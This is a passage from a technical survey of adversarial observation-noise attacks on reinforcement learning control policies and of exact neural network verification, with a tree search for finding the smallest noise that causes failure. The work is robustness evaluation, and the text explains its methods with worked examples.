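Recent work has mostly changed what the attacker may do or know. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that attacks on critical moments require the attacker to be able to intervene at scattered times throughout an episode. Their attack, SequΛ, is limited to a few consecutive steps. On simulated robots with continuous actions, they found that these short attacks could drastically reduce performance and were as effective as attacks on separate steps.

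The restriction also makes the search much smaller. An episode of 1,000 steps has 996 windows of five consecutive steps, but about 8 trillion ways to choose any five steps. A failure found this way still gives a valid upper bound on ε*, because the unrestricted attacker could use the same noise. The bound may be loose if the smallest attack needs noise throughout the episode.

Fan and colleagues limited the attacker's knowledge instead. Their attacker has no access to the victim's network, only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the task environment to practise in. It uses these to train three models: a substitute policy, a predictor of the next observation, and a score that separates recorded states from those the substitute reached during training. It then uses projected gradient descent through all three models to find noise that should lead the substitute into a high-scoring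 state. The attacker adds this noise to the victim's observations, relying on the victim to react as the substitute does.

The attacked policies were trained to earn reward while limiting safety violations. In four of the five simulated tasks, an episode lasted up to 300 steps and each step counted as at most one violation. At the largest cap shown for each task, average violations rose from 1.1 to 125 for a car driving in a circle, from 0.1 to 257 for a car in a corridor, from 0 to 256 for a drone in a corridor, and from 0.2 to 55 for a drone flying in a circle. In the fifth task, a driving simulator, they rose from 0.01 to 12. Average reward there stayed within 4% of normal, so someone who monitored only reward could easily have missed the attack.

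Fan and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. They added the noise to the encoded camera image and motion readings that its policy receives. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, in none of the 5 runs with random noise under the same cap, and in none of the 20 runs without noise.

These results are strong evidence of danger, but the attack is clearly not optimal, since random noise caused more violations than the attack did in 3 of the 15 combinations of task and cap. More access didn't always help either. In another test on the robot, the attack followed the gradient of the victim's own estimate of future safety costs, and the robot left the track in only 3 of 10 runs. The estimate was nearly flat within the cap, and following its gradient mostly made the robot slow down.

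Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked teams of policies in which the unaffected members may compensate for a teammate's mistakes. In their MinMax attack, the attacker first chooses harmful actions a for the compromised members by solving

max over a of [ min over v of Q(s, a, u + v) ].

Here u is the other members' normal actions, v is a limited correction they might make, and Q is a network's estimate of future safety cost or, in a second version, reward. Projected gradient descent then searches for noise that brings the compromised policies' actions as close as possible to the chosen ones.

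In a simulated hand-manipulation task with six policies, attacking three of them with noise capped at 0.06 raised one team's safety cost from 0 to 21.4. The best existing attack raised it to 18.6, a modest difference given that each figure had a spread of more than 9. The team's reward was 627, slightly above its normal 619. Like the critical point attack, MinMax chooses its target actions before checking whether noise within the cap can cause them. It may therefore target an action that the noise cannot cause and miss a less harmful one that would have been enough to cause a failure.

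### From a fixed cap to an estimate of ε*

Most of these attacks take a cap as given, so a tester who wants to estimate ε* repeats them at many caps:

1. Choose a set of starting states from which the policy is safe without noise.
2. Choose a range of caps, such as 0.5% to 5% in steps of 0.1%.
3. For each starting state and cap, run the attack several times with different random seeds.
4. Replay every failing sequence in the simulator to confirm it.
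5. For each starting state, record the smallest cap at which any run succeeded.

The recorded cap is an upper bound on ε* for that starting state, and the lowest cap across all starting states is an upper bound for the whole set. Running several different attacks and keeping the lowest cap can only tighten the bound. One success out of hundreds of attempts is enough, because a single failing sequence proves the bound. Selecting the best run this way would distort an estimate of the average.

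Suppose ten runs from one starting state give these results:

| Cap | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The upper bound on the smallest noise that causes failure is 1.8%. Every run succeeded at 2.5%, but that figure measures the attack's reliability, and reporting it as the noise needed for failure would make the policy look more robust than it is.

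Halving the range, by testing 2.0% first and then moving up or down, would be quicker but is reliable only with an exact method. A policy that can fail at 1.8% can also fail at 2.0%, but a heuristic attack may find the failure at 1.8% and miss it at 2.0%, as in the table. The halving search would then have moved up and settled on 2.2%. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that their attack on two or three members did the most harm at a cap of about 0.06 and less at some larger caps. The worst possible harm cannot fall as the cap rises, so the decline came from the attack's search.

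Total violations can also be a misleading measure of an attack's success. For Fan and colleagues' circling drone, violations per step rose from 0.09 at a cap of 0.01 to 0.26 at a cap of 0.20. Total violations fell at the larger caps because the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, leaving fewer steps in which to count violations. To estimate ε*, the tester should record whether the failure happened at all.

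The number of seeds matters most near the bound, where successes are rare. If each run has a 10% chance of success, ten runs find a failure 65% of the time, and it takes 22 runs to reach 90%. Testing 50 starting states at 20 caps with 10 seeds each takes 10,000 runs. A single learned adversary can handle all the starting states, but training one for each cap and seed still takes 200 training runs.

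Once a sweep has found a failing sequence, the tester can often reduce its noise without running the attack again. Noise in Cart Pole matters only through the pushes it causes, so the tester can shrink the noise at each step towards zero, stopping just before the push would change. The cart and pole still follow the same path and the pole still falls, so the largest noise remaining at any step is a new upper bound on the smallest noise that causes failure. A sequence found at 1.8% might need only 1.7%. However, this method reduces the noise along only one direction at each step, and a different combination of errors in the four readings might cause the same push with less noise.

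## Computing the smallest noise that changes one decision

Shrinking the noise in a failing sequence tests only one direction at each step. To find the smallest noise in any direction, we can begin with a single step. Fix an observation x, a cap ε and an action a that the policy does not normally take there. Then ask a verifier:

Is there a δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε that makes the policy choose a when it observes x + δ?

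For a policy that takes the action with the highest score, the question is whether some noise δ within the cap makes the score of a at x + δ at least as high as every other score. If so, the verifier returns such a δ, and anyone can check it by running the network on x + δ. If not, the verifier proves that no noise within the cap causes a. Cart Pole has only one alternative push, so one question covers each observation. With more actions, we ask about each wrong action separately and keep the lowest threshold.

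One wrong push rarely topples the pole, so finding ε*, the smallest noise that causes failure, also requires a search over many steps. Each step of that search depends on finding the smallest noise that changes one decision.

### Linear pieces

Exact verification relies on the fact that, for any given input, each rectified linear unit (ReLU) in a network is in one of two states. The unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

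Once we fix which units are active, every score is a linear function of the noise δ. The network therefore consists of linear pieces, one for each pattern of active and inactive units. The cap is linear too, since it requires each entry of δ to lie between −ε and ε. Checking a piece means looking for a δ that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even with thousands of variables.

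The problem is hard because there can be so many pieces. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a straightforward solver may try them all. For 300 units, that would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear programs.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Here is an invented policy with two readings, the pole's angle θ and its angular velocity ω, both in percent of their ranges. It has two hidden units:

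h₁ = max(0, θ + ω)

h₂ = max(0, θ − ω − 2)

The score of a right push is h₁, and the score of a left push is 1 + 3h₂. The policy pushes left if the left score is at least as high as the right score. Suppose the true readings are θ = 2 and ω = 1. Then h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0, so right scores 3, left scores 1, and the policy pushes right.

Now add noise δ₁ to the angle and δ₂ to the angular velocity. The sums inside the two units become 3 + δ₁ + δ₂ and −1 + δ₁ − δ₂. Two units give four patterns:

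| Active units | Left score minus right score | Smallest noise that causes a left push | Cap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | −2 − δ₁ − δ₂ | (−1, −1) | 1% |
| h₁ and h₂ | −5 + 2δ₁ − 4δ₂ | (5/6, −5/6) | 0.83% |
| Neither | 1 | (−1.5, −1.5) | 1.5% |
| h₂ only | −2 + 3δ₁ − 3δ₂ | (−1, −2) | 2% |

When both units are active, the margin under a cap ε is highest at δ₁ = ε and δ₂ = −ε, where it equals −5 + 6ε. This reaches zero at ε = 5/6. At (5/6, −5/6) the sums inside the units are 3 and 2/3, both positive, so both units are active and the noise belongs to this piece. The last two rows need large noise because h₁ switches off only when δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ −3.

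The exact threshold is the lowest of the four caps, 5/6 of a percent. Projected gradient descent starting from zero noise would not find it. At zero noise only h₁ is active, and the margin rises as either reading falls, so the attack lowers both readings and needs a cap of 1%. With a cap of 0.9%, only random starts where δ₁ exceeds δ₂ by more than 1 lead to a left push, and these starts cover about 10% of the allowed noise region.

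### How a verifier avoids checking every piece

A verifier can often rule out most patterns before it solves anything. With a cap of 0.8%, the sum inside h₁ stays between 1.4 and 4.6, so h₁ is always active. The sum inside h₂ ranges from −2.6 to 0.6, so h₂ could be either. That leaves two cases:

- If h₂ is inactive, the margin is at most −2 + 1.6 = −0.4.
- If h₂ is active, the margin is at most −5 + 4.8 = −0.2.

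The two cases cover all the allowed noise and neither margin reaches zero, which proves that no noise up to 0.8% changes the push. With a cap of 0.9%, the second case allows a margin of 0.4 at δ = (0.9, −0.9). The verifier returns that noise, and running the network on the readings 2.9 and 0.1 confirms it, giving 3.4 for left and 3 for right.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a verifier for larger networks by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex keeps a trial value for every variable and temporarily lets some of these values break the ReLU rule. It repairs the violations one at a time and only occasionally has to split on a unit, treating it first as active and then as inactive. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how each split replaces one problem with two, which is why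 delaying the splits matters a great deal.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype system that warns drones to turn away from other aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, about ten times as many as earlier methods could handle. The researchers proved, for example, that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is within a given distance and on a collision course.

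Many newer verifiers use branch and bound. They first use a fast method to compute an upper limit on the margin over the whole region of noise. If the limit is negative, the proof is finished. If not, they split the region or a unit in two and repeat the calculation on each part, where the limits are tighter. A complete verifier continues until it has settled every part, so it always reaches an answer given enough time.

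### Binary search for the threshold

A verifier answers the question for one cap at a time. To find the threshold, we start with a range whose lower end is 0 and whose upper end is a cap already known to change the action, such as the 1% from the gradient attack. We then test the midpoint. Failing noise makes the midpoint the new upper end, and a proof makes it the new lower end. For the invented policy, the search goes like this:

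| Cap tested | Verifier returns | Range left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Proof | 0.5% to 1% |
| 0.75% | Proof | 0.75% to 1% |
| 0.875% | Failing noise | 0.75% to 0.875% |
| 0.8125% | Proof | 0.8125% to 0.875% |
| 0.84375% | Failing noise | 0.8125% to 0.84375% |

The search works because a larger cap allows all the noise that a smaller one does. It stops when the range is narrower than a chosen tolerance. At that point it has found a noise within the upper cap that changes the decision, and proved that no noise within the lower cap does, though it never reaches 5/6 exactly. Each question halves the range, so narrowing it from width W to tolerance τ takes about log₂(W/τ) questions. Narrowing it from 1% to 0.01% takes seven.

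If the verifier runs out of time on a question, neither end of the range can move. The range is still valid, but it may be too wide to be useful. Timeouts tend to happen near the threshold, where the best margin is close to zero and a rough limit can't determine its sign. A binary search moves toward the threshold, so its questions tend to get harder. For example, the proof at 0.5% needs no split because h₂ can't become active, but the proof at 0.8125% needs one.

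### Grading an attack on handwritten digits

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, by Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill, introduced the idea of grading attacks against certified minima. Its digit network had 24 neurons in each layer and fewer than 100 hidden neurons in all, and it classified 97% of digits correctly.

They picked 10 images and tried to make the network mistake each one for each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 cases. They attacked with the Carlini–Wagner optimiser, which Lin and colleagues also used in their strategically timed attack. Its result set the upper end of a binary search, and Reluplex checked each step until the range was narrower than 0.001, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

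Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with the L1 norm and with a second network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. The L1 norm requires absolute values, which they built from ReLUs using |z| = max(0, 2z) − z. This added one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels and slowed verification. The search also needs more verifier queries. L1 attacks on the ordinary network averaged 7.55 in size, and reaching the tolerance from there takes 13 queries, compared with six from the L-infinity average of 0.063.

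The middle columns of this table cover only the cases where the search finished:

| Network and norm | Finished, of 90 | Average attack size | Average certified minimum | Average gap | Average gap over all 90, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% | 3.3% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% | 10.6% |
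| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% | 4.5% |

The L-infinity gap averaged about 12% on both networks, which is good for a heuristic. But in many cases the certified minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the noise the attack found, so the attack used 1.4 to 1.7 times as much noise as necessary.

The attack missed the smallest noise for the same reason as in the two-unit example, because the gradient led away from it and towards a worse local optimum. When Carlini and colleagues started the attack a small step in the direction of the certified minimum, it found that minimum. Random starting steps didn't help much. The misses were also clustered, because when the attack did badly on an image for one wrong digit, it often did badly for others. The 90 cases are therefore less informative than 90 independent ones.

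### The cases that did not finish

On the ordinary network, only 38 of the 90 L-infinity searches finished. The average attack size was 0.042 in the finished searches and 0.063 over all 90, which implies about 0.078 in the 52 unfinished ones. The average minimum of 0.038 covers only the finished searches, so it describes images and targets that were easier to attack than average.

The effect on the 12% gap is harder to judge. For unfinished cases, Carlini and colleagues used the smallest failing noise found before time ran out. The true minimum can't be larger, so the 6.0% gap over all 90 cases is a lower bound. The two averages imply that the search had improved on the attack by only about 2% in the unfinished cases. Either the attack was already close to the minimum, or Reluplex ran out of time before finding smaller noise, so the attack may have done better or worse on these hard cases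 than on the easy ones. The figure for the adversarially trained network is much more reliable because 81 of its 90 searches finished.

The same problem affects the paper's result on adversarial training. Many defences that stopped the attacks of their day failed against later ones. A certified minimum doesn't depend on any particular attack, so it can show whether a defence has made the network more robust or has only made one attack fail. In the 35 cases that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and that improvement holds for those images against any future attack.

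Those 35 cases all come from the easy group, though. The average attack size grew by a factor of 4.3 in those cases but by only 3.5 over all 90, so the typical benefit was probably smaller than a factor of 4.2. Adversarial training lowered the minimum in 7 of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average, so someone who tested a single image could have concluded that the training did harm.

It is unclear why the adversarially trained network was so much easier to verify. Its minima were larger, which should have made the searches longer. Carlini and colleagues checked whether fewer of its ReLUs switched between active and inactive on the way from the original image to the failing one, but found no significant difference.

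### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues stated that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems can be checked quickly, but no algorithm can find a solution quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired flaws in the original proof.

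One half of the proof shows that a yes answer is quick to check. The original argument used the failing input as evidence, but didn't show that it could be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the pattern of active units instead. Given the right pattern, solving a single linear program confirms that a failing input exists.

The other half shows how to turn a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, with three entries in each condition, and the task is to satisfy them all at once. Each variable becomes an input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the hidden units check the conditions. The network must also rule out in-between inputs such as 0.4. The original construction failed to do this and accepted every value from 0 to 1. The repaired version computes

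max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

The problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of the paper, shows that it is also NP-hard when every unit is a ReLU. However, if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the time needed to solve it grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the network. These results describe the worst case as networks grow and don't predict how long the computation will take for a particular trained policy.

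### What verifiers can handle now

The verification community runs an annual competition on shared hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It found counterexamples for 1,182 of them and returned proofs for 1,982. Here are the results for a selection of the question sets:

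| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Small image classifiers, short time limit | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 180 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
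| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

In 2017, some ACAS Xu questions took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question, and the winner needed about two seconds for many of them. The small image classifiers have seven layers of 250 neurons, far more than the digit network of 2017, and the time limit averaged 30 seconds per question. But of the 152 questions solved for these classifiers, 127 had counterexamples and only 25 ended in a proof, which a certified minimum always requires.

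Difficulty depends more on how many units the noise can switch on or off than on the number of parameters. The best tool solved every problem involving VGG-16, the largest network, but some of those problems allowed noise on only a single pixel.

The solve rates also depend on the choice of questions. The CIFAR-100 set excludes questions that a basic method can already prove. Another set has 60 questions about classifiers trained to be easier to certify. The organisers drew these from 60,000 questions, of which only 5% had timed out, but deliberately included 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. The best tool solved 63% of this set.

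Another set tests the worst case by encoding random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables as networks. Its designer knew all the answers in advance, so it can also expose faulty verifiers. Four tools solved all 100 problems.

Elsewhere the correct answers are mostly unknown. The organisers check every counterexample by running it through the network, but they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. One entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about two small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, so all 200 counted as correct. I would not rely on these proofs yet, because the designers had already removed the questions where a strong attack succeeded, and the organisers rejected 10 of ACT's answers in other sets. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually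 to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Vibecheck came second. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 questions, and the organisers rejected none of its answers.

For a control policy that uses a small ReLU network and takes only a few readings, today's tools can usually answer the single-step question within seconds. The two leading tools solved all 80 questions in a set about the stability of a simulated quadrotor with six inputs, where the time limit averaged under 30 seconds per question. For policies of this size, finding ε* is difficult mostly because of the number of steps.

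## Searching whole trajectories for the smallest noise that causes failure

A verifier can find the smallest noise that forces one wrong action, but a failure usually takes several wrong actions, and finding ε* requires working out which ones. In a 15-step episode of Cart Pole, the attacker chooses 60 errors, four at each step. Krish and colleagues replace this continuous search with a search over the finite set of action sequences.

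### From noise to a tree of actions

The method relies on three assumptions:

- The policy chooses from a finite list of actions.
- The simulator is deterministic, so the same state and action always produce the same next state.
- The policy's action depends only on the current observation, with no memory of earlier ones.

Under these assumptions, the starting state and the sequence of actions determine every later state, regardless of what noise caused the actions. So for each action sequence, we need only consider the smallest noise that produces it.

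Let c(x, a) be the smallest noise that makes the policy choose action a in state x:

c(x, a) = min ‖δ‖ such that π(x + δ) = a.

This is the threshold that a verifier and a binary search can compute for a single decision. It is zero for the action that the policy would take anyway. Because the policy has no memory, the noise used at one step doesn't change how much is needed at the next, except by changing the state. Once the actions are fixed, so are the states, and the attacker can choose the smallest noise at each step separately. The smallest per-step cap that allows the whole sequence is then its largest single cost:

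cost of a(0), …, a(k−1) = max over t of c(x(t), a(t)).

ε* is the lowest such cost among all action sequences that reach an unsafe state within the horizon.

The possible sequences of actions form a tree. The starting state is the root, every later state is a node, and every action is a branch leading to a new state. Each branch is labeled with the smallest noise that forces its action, and the noise needed for a whole path is the largest label along it. The search ranks paths by this noise from the start. The critical point attack of Sun and colleagues also lists sequences of actions, but it ranks them by predicted danger and looks for the noise afterwards.

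The search needs the policy's weights, because the verifier analyses the network. It also needs a simulator that can start from any given state and run for one step, but it doesn't need the simulator's equations.

### The search

The search keeps a list of open branches, meaning branches that start from a state it has already reached but that it hasn't yet followed. With each one, it stores the cost of the path from the root up to and including that branch. It then works as follows:

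1. At the starting state, compute the cost of every action and add all the branches to the list.
2. Take the open branch with the lowest path cost off the list.
3. Run the simulator for one step with that branch's action.
4. If the new state is unsafe, stop and return the path, the noise at each step and the path cost.
5. If the new state is safe and the horizon is not yet reached, compute the cost of every action there and add the new branches to the list.
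6. Return to step 2.

If the list runs out, no noise of any size can cause a failure within the horizon. This search is a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a road network, but it ranks routes by their worst stretch instead of their total length.

In this invented example, the policy has two actions, left (L) and right (R), and a horizon of three steps. At the start, the policy chooses L without noise, and forcing R requires 0.9% noise. After L, it chooses L again without noise, and forcing R requires 0.4%. After LL, it chooses L without noise and the pole stays up, while forcing R requires 1.2% and makes the pole fall. After LR, it chooses R without noise and the pole stays up, while forcing L requires 0.7% and makes the pole fall. If the first push is R, the pole falls whatever happens next, so the attacker needs no further noise.

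| Branch followed | Result | Open branches and their path costs (%) | Lower bound on ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Start | L 0, R 0.9 | 0 |
| L | Safe so far | LL 0, LR 0.4, R 0.9 | 0 |
| LL | Safe so far | LLL 0, LR 0.4, R 0.9, LLR 1.2 | 0 |
| LLL | Safe at the horizon | LR 0.4, R 0.9, LLR 1.2 | 0.4% |
| LR | Safe so far | LRR 0.4, LRL 0.7, R 0.9, LLR 1.2 | 0.4% |
| LRR | Safe at the horizon | LRL 0.7, R 0.9, LLR 1.2 | 0.7% |
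| LRL | Pole falls | R 0.9, LLR 1.2 | ε* = 0.7% |

The path LRL needs noise of 0, 0.4% and 0.7% at its three steps, so the whole path needs 0.7%. LRR needs no noise for its last push, but the whole path still needs 0.4% because the attacker has to force R at the second step.

The search first follows the path the policy would take without noise. If that path ended in failure, ε* would be 0. Otherwise the search returns to the place where the attacker needs the least noise to make the policy deviate. In this example, it computed thresholds at four of the seven states in the full tree where the policy chooses a push (the start, L, LL and LR). It never examined what happens after R, because every path through R requires noise of at least 0.9%.

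The printed pseudocode has two errors. Line 21 stores the noise for a forced action under the policy's normal action instead of under the forced action. This overwrites the normal action's value of zero and leaves the forced action off the list. The main function also returns the noise for the last branch followed instead of the largest noise on the path. If the failure needing the least noise in the example had begun with R, the function would have returned 0 instead of 0.9%, because the pushes after R need no noise. Krish and colleagues correctly define a path's noise as the largest on the path in their text, and their proof uses that definition.

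The pseudocode also ranks the open branches by their own noise instead of by the largest noise on the path through them. With the two slips corrected, that order still leads to a failing path whose largest noise is as small as possible. However, the open branch with the least noise can be one that needs none itself but lies below a branch that needs a lot. A tester who stops early should therefore also record the largest noise on any branch followed so far, which is also a valid lower bound on the noise needed to cause failure.

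### Why the first failure found is the cheapest

If the search has not yet reached an unsafe state, every path from the root that ends in failure within the horizon has at least one branch that the search hasn't followed. Otherwise, it would have found the failure. The search has already reached the state where the first of these branches begins and listed every action there, so that branch is open.

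Any failing path that the search hasn't found passes through an open branch on the list. The largest noise on the whole path is at least as large as the largest noise up to that branch, since adding steps can't lower a maximum. Every such path therefore needs at least as much noise as the open branch with the smallest maximum.

When the search follows the open branch that requires the least noise and reaches an unsafe state, it has found a failing path. No other failing path requires less noise, so the amount this path requires is ε*.

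Krish and colleagues prove the same thing by contradiction. If another failing path needed less noise, each of its branches would need less noise than the branch that needs the most on the returned path. The search would have followed all of them before reaching that branch, and it would have stopped at the failure they lead to.

The proof covers every possible noise sequence because each one produces some path in the tree. The search can leave a path unfinished only after showing that the path requires at least as much noise as the one it returns.

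### Stopping early

The first half of the proof holds even if the search is unfinished. Until it finds a failure, the smallest noise required by any open branch is a lower bound on ε*. A tester who stopped the example after LLL would have no failing sequence but could certify that no noise below 0.4% causes failure.

The bound never gets worse as the search continues. Each new branch needs at least as much noise as the branch it grew from, so the smallest amount on the list can only rise or stay the same. The bound often stays at zero at first. In a 15-step episode, the search follows the noise-free path for 15 steps before it considers any noise.

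A successful attack can shorten the search. Suppose an attack on the example policy has made the pole fall by forcing R at the start, with 0.9% noise. The tester can then delete every open branch that requires 0.9% noise or more, including LLR, because none of them could lead to a smaller failing noise. If the tester stopped after LLL, the attack and the unfinished search would show that ε* is between 0.4% and 0.9%.

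### Other noise budgets

The rule that a path costs as much as its most expensive branch comes from the per-step cap. For a budget that limits the total over the episode, the same tree works with a different rule for combining the costs, though Krish and colleagues tested only the cap. In the example, the three cheapest ways to fail compare like this:

| Path | Largest noise | Sum of noise | Root of summed squares | Steps with noise |
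|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRL | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.81% | 2 |
| R, then no noise | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1 |
| LLR | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1 |

LRL is the smallest attack when the budget caps the noise at each step or limits the root of the summed squares. Forcing R at the start is smaller when the budget limits the plain sum, and it uses fewer noisy steps than LRL. A search that minimises the per-step cap doesn't favour failures with few noisy steps, because adding noise below the maximum at other steps doesn't raise the cap.

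The norm used at each single step can also change, as long as the verifier supports it.

### The verifier and its tolerance

To compute each branch's cost, the researchers used nnenum, a complete verifier for ReLU networks that one of them, Stanley Bak, helped to develop. It represents a region of inputs as a star set. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, define this kind of set as all the points

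x = c + Vα, where Cα ≤ d.

Here c is a centre point, the columns of V are directions, and the inequalities limit α, which sets how far to move in each direction. When the set passes through a layer of weights W and constants b, the centre becomes Wc + b and the directions become WV, while the limits on α stay the same. Cutting the set in two with a flat boundary adds one inequality to each half. Both operations are exact, and a linear program can find the largest value of any score over the set.

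For the two-unit policy solved by hand earlier, with noise capped at 0.9%, let α be the noise (δ₁, δ₂). The second unit switches on at δ₁ − δ₂ = 1, so the verifier splits the star set there. The half where that unit is active contains the failing noise (0.9, −0.9). Because α is still the original noise, the solution gives the failing noise directly.

Such a counterexample also supplies the noise sequence that the search returns. If the verifier output only yes or no, the search would still find the minimum noise size, but not the readings that cause the failure.

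nnenum is no longer among the leading tools. Ladner and colleagues ranked it 11th of 13 in the 2026 competition, although it entered only 12 of the 24 question sets in the main track and ran without a graphics processor. The tree search doesn't depend on nnenum, so a faster complete verifier could replace it without changing the proof.

The binary search for the noise each branch requires stopped at a tolerance of 0.01% of the range. If the path search ranks branches by the smallest noise found to work and returns a path that requires 0.70%, then every other failing path has a branch that requires more than about 0.69%, so ε* is between 0.69% and 0.70%.

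These errors don't add up along the path, because the search scores a path by the largest noise at any step. If it summed the noise over all steps instead, 15 steps could contribute an error of up to 0.15%. Even an error of 0.01% matters more when the minimum noise is small. That error is less than a hundredth of the 1.6% found for Cart Pole, but a tenth of a minimum of 0.1%.

### How large the tree can get

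With two actions and 15 steps, the tree has at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 complete paths. With 16 actions, it has up to 16¹⁵, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. Checking that many paths at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years.

Each state also requires several calls to the verifier. Finding the smallest noise that forces an action, to within 0.01% of a reading's full range, takes 14 calls. A state in Cart Pole has one action to force, so it needs at most 14 calls, while a state with 16 actions needs up to 15 × 14 = 210. At one second per call, the full Cart Pole tree would take about five days.

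The search usually skips most of the tree, though how much it skips depends on the policy. Before returning an answer, it has to follow every path that needs less noise than ε*, up to the horizon. If noise below ε* can change the push at only 5 of the 15 steps on each path, the search has 2⁵ = 32 paths to rule out. If it can change the push at 10 steps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With 16 actions, if the attacker can cause any of three at every step, there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million.

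A robust policy can therefore be harder to certify than a fragile one. The search stops early when a small amount of noise causes failure, but when ε* is high, it has to rule out all the paths that smaller noise can produce. But if a policy is robust because noise below ε* rarely changes its actions, the tree stays small. Krish and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the number of paths is manageable, so they limited the length of the trajectories.

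### Searching backward from a collision

The search can also start from a failure and work backward. At each step it considers the states that could have come just before the current one, and it stops when it reaches a safe state. The path cost and the proof stay the same, but the simulator must run in reverse.

Searching backward from failure suits a system with many possible starting states and few ways to fail. Krish and colleagues used this method for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Two aircraft can begin an encounter from a huge range of positions, but a collision means they are within 500 feet of each other. The researchers chose collision states and searched backward for the safe states that could have led to them.

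According to Bak and Tran, the system issues one of five advisories every second: do nothing, turn weakly left or right at 1.5° per second, or turn strongly left or right at 3° per second. To go back one step from a collision after a strong left turn, the search moves both aircraft to where they were a second earlier and undoes 3° of turning. It then calculates how much noise would have made the policy choose a strong left turn in that earlier state. If the policy would have chosen it anyway, the step requires no noise.

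In a forward search, every state has exactly one action that needs no noise, the one the policy would choose anyway. In a backward search, a state may have several predecessors that lead to it without noise, or none, because the policy might never enter that state unless noise changes its action. In a simplified example with two actions, the predecessors that need no noise run out after two steps, and continuing backward then requires at least 0.4% noise.

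The ACAS Xu policy has some memory, because its choice among 45 networks depends partly on the previous advisory. It therefore satisfies the third assumption only if the state includes that advisory as well as the positions and headings. In a forward search, the path already determines the previous advisory, but a backward search has to consider all five possibilities, as Bak and Tran do in their analysis, because each one selects a different network.

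A backward search doesn't need a fixed horizon. It starts from a collision, and with enough noise it should eventually reach a safe state. Without a horizon, a forward search could follow a well-trained policy's free path forever, because the policy may never fail on it. Krish and colleagues, in a simplified example, counted a state as safe when the system would issue two "clear of conflict" advisories in a row. Bak and Tran used a stricter definition, which required the aircraft to start more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's operating range.

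Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors and searched backward from whole regions of collision states, after rounding the observations so that each region contained finitely many cases. They found collisions that can happen in the original system without any noise, so ε* is 0 for those encounters. Krish and colleagues included sensor noise but started from one collision state at a time, with both aircraft at fixed speeds, and reported only cases that would have been safe without noise.

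### Looking for the most fragile start

Each tree gives ε* for one starting state or, in a backward search, for one final state. To find the most fragile state in a whole set, Krish and colleagues put the tree search inside Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the lowest value of a function that is slow to compute.

The method fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the minima computed so far. For every untested state x, the model gives a predicted minimum μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The next state to test is the one with the highest value of

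Φ((y − μ(x) − κ) / σ(x)),

where y is the lowest minimum found so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and κ is a constant. With κ = 0, the formula gives the probability that x will improve on y.

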